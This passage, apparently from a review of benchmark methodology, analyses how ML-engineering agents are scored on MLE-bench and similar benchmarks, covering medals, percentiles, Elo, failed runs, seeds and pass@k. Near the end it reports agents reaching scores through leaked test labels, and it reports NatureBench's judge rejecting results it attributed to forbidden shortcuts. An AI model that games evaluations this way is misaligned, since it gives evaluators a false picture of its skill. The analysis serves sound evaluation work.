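The leaf competition also has a tie at the top, but only 24 teams share it, each with a log loss of 0. Gold therefore requires a perfect score, while silver and bronze allow a small error. Suppose the new test set has 99 leaves. A model that is certain and correct about 98 of them, but gives the right species only a 90% probability for the last, has a log loss of $-\ln(0.9)/99\approx 0.001$, which is enough for silver.

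Medal rates cannot distinguish better results from worse ones on tasks where no submission earns a medal. This was the case for nine tasks in *MLE-World*, so it bases its conclusions on leaderboard percentiles.

The any-medal rate also ignores how far a score is above the bronze cut-off. Li, Murtadha and colleagues compare PRAXIST and Claude Code in detail on 19 medium- and high-complexity competitions. Both systems won 14 medals, so their any-medal rates on this selection are equal, but 11 of PRAXIST's medals were gold, compared with 5 of Claude Code's. Reporting gold, silver and bronze separately, as MLE-bench does, shows this difference but does not identify near misses.

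### Crowded leaderboards

On a crowded leaderboard, most entrants have almost the same score. MLE-bench's maintainers list three competitions in which the top score is very close to the median: the one on toxic comments, and the December 2021 and May 2022 competitions in Kaggle's Tabular Playground series.

For the December 2021 competition, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives a median accuracy of 0.953 and a single cut-off of 0.956 for bronze, silver and gold. An agent at the median would reach gold, or come close to it, by getting three more rows per thousand right.

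Chance alone would rarely carry it that far. Under the usual 10% rule, the new test set has about 400,000 rows, and the standard error of an accuracy of 0.956 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.956\times 0.044}{400{,}000}}\approx 0.0003$$

The gap between the median and the medals is therefore about nine standard errors. But the medal cut-offs differ by less than 0.001, so which medal an agent wins could easily depend on chance. A slight difference in difficulty between the old and new test sets could also change the medal, and a larger difference could move the agent across all the cut-offs.

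In the toxic-comment competition, the median AUC is 0.9808, bronze starts at 0.9864 and gold at 0.9874. The differences are small in absolute terms but larger as a share of the remaining error. A model at the median ranks 1.92% of positive-negative pairs wrongly, compared with 1.36% at the bronze cut-off. That 29% reduction is a real improvement, whereas moving from bronze to gold reduces the error by only another 7%. The competition keeps its original test set, so the agent and the human entrants were scored on the same data.

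Closely bunched scores have not made medals easy for agents to win. Xin and colleagues calculated how often earlier agents on the public leaderboard had won medals in each of their seven competitions. The rate was 9.1% for toxic comments and 0.4% for the May 2022 playground, but 57.0% for detecting cancer in tissue images. When scores are this close, an agent can finish within a fraction of a point of the winners and still get no medal, and the medal rate does not distinguish these near misses from complete failures.

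All three crowded competitions have low complexity. They make up 4% of the full benchmark but 14% of MLE-bench Lite, where earning medals in all three instead of none would raise the any-medal rate by almost 14 points.

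## Ranking an agent against the human leaderboard

An agent that finishes one place below bronze among 1,000 teams wins no medal, even though it beats almost 90% of them. Leaderboard percentile reflects this performance because it measures the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats.

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, use a version that they call the HumanRank score. Their benchmark has more than 200 Kaggle competitions, of which 150 are for training agents and 50 for testing them. A submission at position $p$ among $N$ entries gets

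$$s=1-\frac{p}{N}$$

They calculate $s$ separately for the public and the private leaderboard and take the average, so that neither one biases the result.

Suppose a private leaderboard has ten entries with AUCs of 0.95, 0.93, 0.93, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. An agent with an AUC of 0.91 beats seven of them, so its leaderboard percentile is 70%. It places fourth, which gives $s=0.6$. If the agent places only seventh with the same score on the public leaderboard, where teams have tuned their entries, its public $s$ is 0.3 and its HumanRank score is 0.45.

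The gap between 70% and 0.6 comes from counting the agent's own place, and it becomes negligible on large leaderboards. The published scores suggest that the software counts only the entries ahead of the agent. In the competition on insulting comments, which has 50 teams, the average HumanRank is 0.995. If first place were $p=1$, the private score could not exceed 0.98, and the average of the two leaderboard scores could not exceed 0.99.

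Ties make a bigger difference. An agent with an AUC of 0.90 beats four of the ten entries and ties with three. Its percentile is 40% if only clear wins count, 70% if ties count as wins, and 55% if each tie counts as half. The paper on AIRA2 by Hambardzumyan and colleagues uses a third formula,

$$P=\frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100$$

where $R$ is the rank, so first place gets 100 and last place gets 0. If the agent joins the leaderboard as an eleventh entry and ranks behind the entries it ties with, this gives (11 − 7)/10, or 40%, the same as counting clear wins.

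In the cactus competition, where 150 teams tie for first place, an AUC of 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile. A perfect submission has the same percentile, because *MLE-World* doesn't count ties as wins. Yet the perfect submission wins gold and the other wins no medal, so a tiny difference in score has a large effect on the medal and none on the percentile. A higher raw score never lowers a submission's HumanRank, but raises it only when the submission passes another entry, so Qiang and colleagues are imprecise when they write that a higher raw score always goes with a higher HumanRank.

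### The case for percentile

Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose percentile as their main measure for AIRA2, which they tested on 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium complexity. They argue that medal thresholds hide progress on hard tasks. If an agent improves from the 5th to the 55th percentile in a competition where no agent wins a medal, its medal rate stays the same.

They also argue that thresholds amplify noise. Suppose an agent's results in a large competition vary between the 88th and 92nd percentile from run to run. The agent wins bronze in some runs and nothing in others, even though its percentile changes by only four points.

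Their own results allow a rough test of the second argument. They compared versions of AIRA2 that differed in one component and reported a standard error for each average. Dividing each gap by its combined standard error shows how clearly the measure separates the two versions after 24 hours:

| Change to the agent | Percentile gap | In standard errors | Any-medal gap | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
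| Newer language model | 9.7 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Eight graphics cards instead of one | 15.0 | 2.9 | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 15.0 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Building on earlier solutions | 7.8 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| Agents that can debug as they work | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

Percentile separates the versions more clearly than the medal rate in two of the five comparisons and about as well in the others. This supports the argument somewhat, but less than one might expect, because although medal rates are noisier, the gaps between them are also larger in most of these comparisons. The calculation treats the versions as independent, but they ran on the same competitions, so comparing them competition by competition would be a more precise test.

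The choice of measure can change which agent comes first. These are some of the paper's results after 24 hours:

| Agent | Mean percentile | Any medal | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2, Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 41.1% |
| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |
| MARS+ | 69.9 | 64.4% | 24.4% |
| FM Agent 2.0 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 36.7% |
| AIBuildAI | 68.2 | 64.4% | 12.2% |

AIRA2, which used eight GPUs to CobraAgent's one, scores 8.8 points higher on average percentile but 6.7 points lower on medal rate. If both agents' medal-winning runs averaged the 90th percentile, AIRA2's other runs averaged about the 59th and CobraAgent's about the 8th. CobraAgent would then be the better choice for winning a medal, and AIRA2 for avoiding very poor results.

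Mean percentile can also understate differences at the top of the leaderboard. FM Agent 2.0 won gold three times as often as AIBuildAI, but their mean percentiles differ by only 1.4 points. In a competition with 1,315 teams, climbing from the last bronze place to the last gold place adds about nine points. Going from the 5th percentile to the 14th adds the same nine points and is usually much easier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that gains become harder at higher percentiles, because the remaining competitors are better, but an average gives every point the same weight.

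### Medals and percentiles for the same submissions

An appendix to *MLE-World* compares the two measures on 306 submissions. The paper trains a model to predict what a program would print, including error messages and the validation score. An agent can use these predictions to choose which of several candidate programs to run.

The comparison covers six search policies, or ways of choosing the next program. Base AIDE is the ordinary scaffold without predictions. Sequential revises a program repeatedly, Pairwise compares candidates two at a time, and Fusion combines several candidates into a new program. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the best predicted score, while UCB also gives a bonus to candidates whose outcome is uncertain. Each policy ran with three seeds on 17 low-complexity competitions from MLE-bench, for a total of 51 runs per policy, and each run had eight hours.

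| Policy | Gold medals | Any medal | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 47.2 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 45.1 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 42.8 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 41.1 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 39.5 |
| Base AIDE | 6 | 11 | 36.9 |

Base AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its runs and Fusion in 5.9%, but Base AIDE's mean percentile was 10.4 points lower. The any-medal rate does little to distinguish the six policies, since four of them won 11 medals each.

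The gold rates depend on very few runs. One run changes a policy's rate by 2.0 points, and Base AIDE and Fusion differ by three gold medals. If each of their nine gold medals had been equally likely to go to either policy, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time.

Seventeen of the 31 gold medals came from the competition on insulting comments. With only 50 teams, it awards gold to the top five, and 17 of the 18 submissions scored high enough. This raised every policy's gold rate by 4 to 6 points but did not help distinguish the policies. Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold medal, and nine of those produced no medal at all.

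The policies' percentiles still differed in competitions where medals were rare or absent. In the bird-call competition, where no policy won a medal, their average percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6, though three policies never produced a valid file. In a competition on English text, only one of the 18 submissions won a medal, but the averages ranged from 2.9 to 53.9.

Pairwise won the most gold medals but had a lower mean percentile than Fusion. Excluding gold-medal runs, its valid submissions averaged the 35.8th percentile, compared with the 45.8th for Fusion. Fusion leads Base AIDE partly because it had only two failed runs, which count as 0, while Base AIDE had 11.

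The percentile ranking was not stable either. In the paper's main experiment, the same six policies had 12 hours per run:

| Policy | Mean percentile, 8 hours | Mean percentile, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 47.2 | 47.5 |
| UCB | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| Pairwise | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| Sequential | 41.1 | 51.3 |
| Best-of-N | 39.5 | 50.2 |
| Base AIDE | 36.9 | 45.4 |

Fusion dropped from first place to fourth, and its lead over Base AIDE shrank to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The extra time may have helped the other policies more, or Fusion may have been lucky in the shorter runs. Either way, the 10.4-point gap is weak evidence that Fusion is the better method in general. Percentile shows differences that medals miss, but 51 runs are too few to rank policies that are only a few points apart.

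### When many entries have similar scores

How much a better score raises an agent's percentile depends on how many human entries lie between the old score and the new one. For example, the competition on English text asks for the spoken form of written words and numbers, such as "twelve" for "12". *MLE-World* reports that an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, so about 107 of the 261 teams lie between these two scores.

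The agent made real progress here, cutting its errors from 36 to 10 per 1,000. Each extra correct answer per 1,000 added about 1.6 percentile points on average, but the same improvement would add almost nothing where the leaderboard has few entries. The percentile measures how many people the agent has overtaken, which may have little to do with how much its predictions improved.

Averaging over many competitions limits the effect. With 17 competitions, a jump of 41 points in one raises the mean by 2.4 points, which is still more than Fusion's lead over Base AIDE in the 12-hour runs.

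### The lower part of the leaderboard

An agent at the 20th percentile has beaten a fifth of the entries, but this may not be much of an achievement. A Kaggle leaderboard can include people who only uploaded the sample submission to try out the site, as well as people who copied a simple public notebook. Each of these entries counts as much toward the percentile as one from a team that worked for three months.

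Suppose that a share $u$ of the entries are copies of the sample file and that an agent beats all of them. If its percentile is $P$, its percentile among the other entries is

$$P'=\frac{P-u}{1-u}$$

with all values written as fractions. If 20% of the entries are copies, an agent at the 20th percentile has beaten nobody who trained a model. The 60th percentile becomes the 50th, and the 90th becomes 87.5. Trivial entries therefore flatter weak agents much more than strong ones.

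Ties also affect the score of an agent that uploads the sample file unchanged. Suppose 20% of the leaderboard entries are copies of that file and none scored lower. The agent's percentile is 0 if only clear wins count, but 20 if ties count as wins. Testing a null agent that copies the sample file would reveal this credit immediately.

The share of trivial entries probably differs between competitions, and it would be fairly easy to estimate. A file with the same prediction in every row has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so a cluster of entries at that score almost certainly consists of such files. For other metrics, benchmark developers could look for a cluster at the score the sample file gets on the original test set. They could then publish a second percentile that leaves these entries out.

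A benchmark can also rank agents against much stronger competitors. ReX-MLE keeps only the best human entries in each medical imaging contest, so its percentiles are not comparable with those from MLE-bench, even for the same agent.

### New test data and old human scores

A percentile compares the agent's score with scores that people achieved earlier, usually on different test data. If the new test set is slightly easier, the agent overtakes people without a better model.

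Even a sample file can rank higher when it is scored on new test cases. Suppose it predicts a 5% probability in every row and 5% of the original test cases were positive, which gives a log loss of 0.199. If only 4.9% of the new test cases are positive, the same file's log loss improves to 0.196. It then beats every human entry that consisted of the same file. If such entries make up 20% of the leaderboard, its percentile rises from 0 to 20.

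On a crowded leaderboard, a small increase in score can also raise an ordinary model's rank substantially. In the December 2021 playground competition, medals start only 0.003 above the median accuracy. If a test set raised a median model's accuracy by that much, the model would move from the 50th percentile to about the 90th or higher.

Something similar may have happened in *MLE-Dojo*. Qiang and colleagues tested eight language models, taking the better of two runs for each task, and report an average HumanRank of 1.000000 for the December 2021 competition. To reach that average, all eight would have had to beat essentially every human entry, including GPT-4o mini, which averaged only 21.2% over the low-complexity competitions. In the eight-hour comparison in *MLE-World*, the policies averaged between 46.3 and 72.7 on the same competition. A difference in the test data or the grading is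 a more likely explanation than eight models all performing that well. Qiang and colleagues warn that data splits may bias their ranking of tasks by difficulty.

Some high ranks have a different cause. On insulting comments, MLE-bench keeps the original test set, yet the eight models averaged 0.995 and the policies in *MLE-World* won gold almost every time. Modern language models are probably much better at this task than the tools the 50 human teams had.

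Shrinking the datasets to speed up runs damages the comparison with people even more, because it changes the test sets and makes the leaderboard scores invalid as a reference. For this reason, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial tasks instead.

### Elo ratings

Percentiles require a human leaderboard, which many research tasks do not have. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with one published result on each of 20 tasks, so a percentile could only be 0 or 100. It reports the valid submission rate, a normalised score and Elo ratings, which rank the agents against each other.

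Elo ratings come from chess. As *AGI-Elo* (2025), a paper on measuring how close models are to mastering a task, explains, the winner of a match gains rating points and the loser gives up the same number. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and A's rating after the match is

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings change. With $K=32$, an agent that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, a win is less likely, so it earns 29 points. On a benchmark, two agents can play a match by attempting the same task, and the one with the better score wins.

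Qiang and colleagues report both Elo and HumanRank, and the two measures sometimes disagree:

| Tasks | Model | HumanRank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 1177 |
| Images | o3-mini | 35.0% | 1207 |
| Text | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 903 |
| Text | DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 1103 |

On image tasks, o3-mini's Elo rating is 30 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it should win only about 54% of their matches. With ten image tasks, this is close to a tie. Elo and HumanRank disagree more on text tasks. DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly lower HumanRank than GPT-4o, but its Elo rating is 200 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 76% of their matches. This could happen if DeepSeek-R1 won most tasks by a little and lost a few by a lot, because Elo counts only who won each match, not by how much.

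Elo ratings also don't measure how good the agents are as a group. In *MLE-Dojo*, the eight models' ratings average about 1000 in every task category. Their average HumanRank is 44% on the low-complexity competitions from MLE-bench but only 26% on image tasks, so they did much worse against people on images. Lupidi and colleagues found that agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks and failed to match it on the other 16. Ratings based only on matches between agents could have been the same if no agent had beaten a published result. Entering the published result as another player would give the ratings a fixed point of comparison.

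An agent that copies the sample file can get a respectable rating if its opponents often fail to produce valid submissions. GPT-4o in the MLAB scaffold produced a valid submission in 44.3% of its MLE-bench runs. If a missing or invalid file loses the match and every valid submission from MLAB beats the sample file, the copying agent would still win 55.7% of its matches against MLAB, and its rating would settle about 40 points above MLAB's.

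## How failed runs enter the average

A run without a valid submission has no leaderboard percentile and no normalised score. An Elo rating can count the run as a loss, but an average needs a number. A benchmark's developers must therefore either assign the run a score or leave it out, and their choice can determine which agent ranks first.

Let $v$ be the valid submission rate, $m$ the mean score over valid runs and $f$ the score assigned to a failure. The mean over all runs is then

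$$\bar s=v\,m+(1-v)\,f$$

### Failures that count as zero

If $f=0$, the formula reduces to $\bar s=v\,m$, so an average meant to measure prediction quality depends equally on completion. *MLE-World* uses this rule for its percentiles. In its eight-hour runs, the ordinary AIDE scaffold produced a valid file 78.4% of the time, and those files averaged the 47.0th percentile, which gives an overall mean of 36.9. The Fusion policy had a valid rate of 96.1% and an average percentile of 49.1 on valid files, which gives an overall mean of 47.2.

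To divide the gap of about 10 points between the two factors, one can multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other:

$$\underbrace{(0.961-0.784)\times\frac{47.0+49.1}{2}}_{\text{validity: }8.5}+\underbrace{(49.1-47.0)\times\frac{0.784+0.961}{2}}_{\text{quality: }1.8}$$

About four-fifths of Fusion's lead therefore comes from failing less often. This split is calculated from the published rates and is not a finding of the paper. Changing the two factors one at a time would attribute between 8.3 and 8.7 points to validity, depending on the order, so the method of splitting makes little difference.

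The other policies show the same effect more strongly:

| Policy | Valid submission | Mean, failures as 0 | Mean over valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 96.1% | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| UCB | 88.2% | 45.1 | 51.1 |
| Pairwise | 92.2% | 42.8 | 46.4 |
| Sequential | 90.2% | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| Best-of-N | 88.2% | 39.5 | 44.8 |
| Base AIDE | 78.4% | 36.9 | 47.0 |

Base AIDE ranks third if failed runs are excluded and last if they count as zero. Pairwise, Sequential and Best-of-N all beat it when failures count as zero, although their valid submissions ranked slightly lower on average than Base AIDE's.

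In the 12-hour runs, which are the paper's main result, Base AIDE again has the lowest overall mean (45.4). But only 84.3% of its runs were valid, and dividing 45.4 by that rate gives a mean of about 54 over valid runs, the highest of the six. Fusion had no failures, so its overall mean and its mean over valid runs are both 47.5.

A more controlled experiment in the same paper also suggests that the gain comes from producing valid files more often. The researchers took 153 saved states from earlier searches, had a language model write four candidate programs for each, and ran them all. Picking one of the four at random gave a valid file 26.1% of the time and a mean percentile of 10.9. Picking at random among the programs that the prediction model expected to work raised these figures to 41.9% and 16.4. Dividing the percentile by the valid rate gives about 42 for the first method and 39 for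 the second, so valid files from the second method were no better on average. Ranking the remaining candidates by predicted score added only 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error.

A gain from fewer crashes has some value, because a user who needs predictions gets none from a crashed run. But a reader who sees a rise of 10 percentile points would probably assume that the agent builds better models.

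### Averages over valid runs only

Leaving failures out creates the opposite error. Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks, on which any working model scores 0.9, and five hard ones, on which it scores 0.3. An agent that completes all ten tasks averages 0.6, while one that crashes on every hard task averages 0.9, because its average includes only valid runs, all of them on easy tasks.

For example, UCB leads Fusion by 2.0 points when only valid runs are averaged, but Fusion leads by 2.1 when failures count as zero. *MLE-World* matches the two policies' runs by competition and seed, giving 51 pairs. In the 44 pairs where both policies produced a valid file, their mean scores were nearly equal, at 52.09 for UCB and 52.22 for Fusion. These pairs contributed only 0.12 points of Fusion's overall 2.10-point lead. The other 1.98 came from six pairs in which only one policy produced a valid file,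 and in five of those it was Fusion.

The average for Fusion's five extra files, calculated from the published means, was only about the 22nd percentile. These files raised Fusion's overall mean, because failed runs count as zero, but lowered its mean over valid runs from 52.2 to 49.1. UCB submitted nothing in its failed runs, so they did not lower its mean over valid runs. Those failures were on hard competitions: three on cleaning up scanned documents, two on bird calls and one on toxic comments.

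The failure on toxic comments may not have been entirely the agent's fault. Six programs timed out, using 5.5 of the eight hours. The only program that finished without an error had no accepted validation score, and the validation server returned an internal server error for its submission. A zero in the average doesn't show whether a server fault contributed to the failure.

*IDA-Bench* averages its normalised scores over valid runs only. A score of 0 on its scale means that the agent did as well as a human-written notebook. The table shows the published averages over valid runs, followed by what the averages over all 25 runs would be if a failure counted as 0 or −1:

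| Model | Valid, of 25 | Matched notebook, of 25 | Valid runs only | Failure = 0 | Failure = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 10 | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 10 | −0.045 | −0.040 | −0.160 |
| o3 | 3 | 1 | −0.082 | −0.010 | −0.890 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 10 | −0.207 | −0.207 | −0.207 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 6 | −0.296 | −0.284 | −0.324 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 3 | −1.315 | −0.894 | −1.214 |

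OpenAI's o3 failed in 22 of 25 runs but ranks third by the published average score, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never failed. On the paper's main measure, the share of all runs that match the notebook, o3 comes last. The paper describes the ranking by average score as consistent with its main results, which is wrong for o3.

The model averaged about one piece of code per run and sometimes wrote up an analysis without running any code. Neither affects its average score. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, submitted group medians in one run and never replaced them with a better model, but the file was valid, so its score counts toward DeepSeek-R1's average.

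Zhou and colleagues report both kinds of average for Auto-MD-bench. Their penalised score gives an invalid run 0, and their non-penalised score leaves it out. Three of the four agents never failed, so only AI Scientist v2, which was invalid in 12 of 45 runs, has two different scores:

| Agent | Valid runs | Penalised | Non-penalised | Mean rank, penalised | Mean rank, non-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
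| Autoresearch | 100% | 0.518 | 0.518 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.517 | 0.517 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| AIDE | 100% | 0.474 | 0.474 | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 73.3% | 0.355 | 0.467 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

The order of the agents is the same on both measures. The mean ranks of AIDE and AI Scientist v2 each move 0.2 towards the other, because AI Scientist v2 overtakes AIDE on a few of the 15 tasks. The gap between their scores changes much more, from 0.119 to 0.007. Together, the two scores suggest that AI Scientist v2 builds models about as good as AIDE's and that its main problem is reliability. The penalised score alone could make its models look much worse than AIDE's.

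The product formula is only approximate here. It gives 0.342 (0.733 × 0.467) rather than 0.355 because Zhou and colleagues average within each task first and then weight the tasks equally. The small difference suggests that AI Scientist v2 failed somewhat more often on tasks where its valid runs scored low. A plain average over its 33 valid runs would give those tasks less weight and be higher, at about 0.484.

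If two agents fail on different tasks, the matched comparison from *MLE-World* is better than either average. It shows how good the models are where both agents finished, and the remaining pairs show how much each agent gained by finishing when the other didn't. The comparison requires results for each run, which many papers don't publish.

### What a failure should be worth

Counting failures as zero makes sense for percentiles, because 0 is the worst possible result. It would be a serious mistake on the *IDA-Bench* scale, where 0 means matching the notebook. All six models average below the notebook, so a failure would score higher than their average valid run, and o3 would move into first place because it submitted almost nothing.

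Auto-MD-bench gives the sample submission a score of 0 and also counts anything worse as 0, so an agent that crashes gets the same penalised score as one that submits constants.

*NatureBench* scores a failure as −1. The benchmark divides the agent's shortfall by the published result, so the meaning of −1 depends on the metric. For accuracy or AUC, it corresponds to a raw score of 0, which is worse than almost any real submission. For an error metric, it corresponds to twice the published error, and a mediocre model could easily do worse. A task often contains several test cases, such as separate datasets, and the rule applies to each. An agent that matches the published result on three datasets and submits nothing for a fourth gets −0.25 for the task.

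The benchmark also reports two rates. Score Rate is the share of tasks with any score at all, which is close to what MLE-bench calls the valid submission rate. Completion Rate is stricter and leaves out scores that a language model, acting as a judge, attributed to a forbidden shortcut. These are the results for three of the twelve models:

| Model | Score Rate | Completion Rate | Median, all tasks | Median, accepted tasks | Mean, all tasks | Mean, accepted tasks |
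|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | −0.007 | −0.007 | −4.54 | −4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 84.4% | −0.055 | +0.001 | −2.81 | −3.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | −0.150 | −0.131 | −8.44 | −8.98 |

GPT-5.5 got a score on 89 of the 90 tasks, but the judge rejected 13 of those scores. GLM-5.1 had no rejected scores but failed to produce a scorable submission on six tasks. Reporting only one rate would make these two kinds of failure look the same.

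Counting these failures as −1 raises the mean score of each of the ten models that had any, because their accepted scores average well below −1. The −1 therefore does not work as a penalty when scores are averaged. The median is a better measure here. Including the failures moves GPT-5.5 from first place to second by median, behind Claude Opus 4.7, and its median would be the same if a failure counted as −100.

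Medal rates need no special score for failed runs, because a run without a valid file wins no medal. OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard treats missing results the same way. According to a footnote, 19 of its figures, from five entries, come from "padding incomplete seeds with failing scores". If a developer has results for only 70 of the 75 competitions in one seed, the other five presumably count as failures.

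Counting missing runs as failures prevents developers from raising their medal rate by leaving out bad runs, but it also makes the affected figures lower limits. Over three seeds, five missing runs could reduce the reported medal rate by up to 2.2 percentage points, and a whole missing seed could remove a third of an agent's medals from the count. The leaderboard does not list how many runs were missing.

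The Operand ensemble, one of the padded entries, has a valid submission rate of 55.1% with a standard error of 14 points. Some of its failures may be missing results rather than signs of erratic behaviour, because a crash and an evaluation the developer did not finish look the same after padding.

### Seeds and standard errors

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, OpenAI asks developers to run at least three seeds and to report the mean with its standard error:

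$$SE=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the seeds' results and $n$ is the number of seeds. For example, MLEvolve's any-medal rate of 61.33 ± 1.33% is consistent with three passes with 45, 45 and 48 medals.

Running more seeds makes the mean more precise without making the agent more consistent. In the 2024 results, Chan and colleagues report medal rates of 16.9 ± 1.1% for AIDE with o1-preview over 16 seeds and 7.6 ± 1.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet over three. Multiplying each ± value by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of seeds, gives a standard deviation of about 4 points for o1-preview and 3 for Claude. For either agent, a single pass through the benchmark can easily be two or three medals above or below the average.

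With only three seeds, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the usual 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of about 2. For MLEvolve's score of 61.33%, that is a margin of almost 6 points. Its 1.8-point lead over Famou-Agent 2.0 is far too small to show which agent is better.

Several leaderboard entries have a standard error of 0.00. Famou-Agent 2.0 won medals in 40.00 ± 0.00% of the high-complexity competitions, or six of 15 in every seed. Identical totals can occur by luck. If an agent always wins a medal in five of the 15 competitions, never wins one in another eight, and has an even chance in each of the remaining two, three seeds will have the same total about 16% of the time.

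The standard error also covers only the variation between runs on the same competitions. The agent might do better or worse on a different set of 75. For a medal rate of 61%, treating the 75 as a random sample would add a standard error of up to 5.6 points. This uncertainty matters less when comparing two agents on the same competitions, but it matters for claims about machine learning in general.

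Failures that count as zero make results noisier. In *MLE-World*, each seed covers 17 competitions, so if a run that would have reached the 54th percentile crashes instead, the mean for that seed falls by about 3 points. This may partly explain why Base AIDE, with eight failures in the 12-hour runs, has a standard error of 4.8, while UCB, with one failure, has a standard error of 0.8.

### The best of several attempts

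Some results count the best of several attempts instead of the average. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. One could estimate it by making exactly $k$ attempts at each task, but Chan and colleagues use all the runs they have. If an agent made $n$ runs in a competition and $c$ of them won a medal, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

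The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs without a medal, divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ runs. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a random set of $k$ runs includes a medal, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over competitions. For a single competition with 16 runs:

| Medals in 16 runs | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 76.7% |
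| 4 | 25.0% | 96.2% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

With $k=1$, the formula gives the ordinary any-medal rate. Chan and colleagues report values of $k$ only up to half the number of runs, $n$. If $k$ equalled $n$, a single lucky medal would give a score of 100%.

The medal rate of AIDE with o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a weaker model, but six attempts take up to six days of computing per competition instead of one.

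The increase to 34.1% is smaller than it might seem. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, and its attempts were independent, eight attempts would succeed in

$$1-(1-0.169)^8\approx 77\%$$

of them. The actual figure is less than half of that, so the agent's medals must be concentrated in certain competitions. It wins some of them often and has little or no chance in most of the others.

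Best-of-eight results also hide failed runs. An agent that wins one medal and crashes seven times gets the same credit as one that wins eight medals. If failures were independent, an agent that produces a valid file only half the time would still produce at least one valid file in 99.6% of sets of eight attempts.

They also leave out the problem of choosing which file to submit. The formula counts a success if any of the eight files wins a medal, but a user without the test labels would have to pick one by its score on validation data, and might pick the wrong one. For an agent that makes eight attempts but can submit only one file, 34.1% is an upper limit. The same caution applies to PRAXIST's 80.0%, which is also a best-attempt result.

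A user who depends on an agent every day may care more about whether it succeeds every time. *IDA-Bench* measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same quarter of tasks | 25% | 25% | 25% |
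| Has a 25% chance on every task | 25% | 58% | 1.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 matched the human notebook on 25% of tasks with one attempt, but it did so in all three attempts on only 5% of tasks. This result is much closer to what we would expect from the agent with a 25% chance on every task, and the researchers suggest that some of DeepSeek-V3's successes came from luck.

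## High scores that do not show skill

An agent can win a medal with every seed without building a good model. For instance, if the task files contain the test labels, every run that finds and uses them will score well, so consistent results do not prove skill. To judge whether a medal reflects skill, readers need to know where the predictions came from.

### Labels left in the task files

The maintainers of MLE-bench publish a list of known faults in its competitions. In four of the 75, something that every agent receives gives the answers away:

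| Competition | Source of the leak | Effect, according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests (`random-acts-of-pizza`) | A field with the giver's username | Perfect predictions are trivial |
| Smartphone positioning (`smartphone-decimeter-2022`) | Positioning logs supplied with the test data | A perfect score is trivial |
| Kidney images (`hubmap-kidney-segmentation`) | A small data file for each test image | A nearly perfect score is trivial |
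| Gesture recognition (`multi-modal-gesture-recognition`) | The public test files | They reveal the test labels |

A request for a free pizza has a giver only if somebody granted it, so a column that identifies the giver reveals the outcome. An agent can exploit this by accident if it trains a standard model on every available column. The model will rely on whichever column best predicts the outcome, and the agent may never check which one that was.

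Medals in these four competitions are weak evidence of skill unless someone has checked that the code did not use the leaked information. They can raise an agent's any-medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points, or by up to 4.5 points on MLE-bench Lite, which includes only one of the four, the pizza competition. If four of MLEvolve's 46 medals came from these competitions, its rate on the other 71 would be 59.2%, and if none did, it would be 64.8%. That difference could change the order of entries that are a few points apart.

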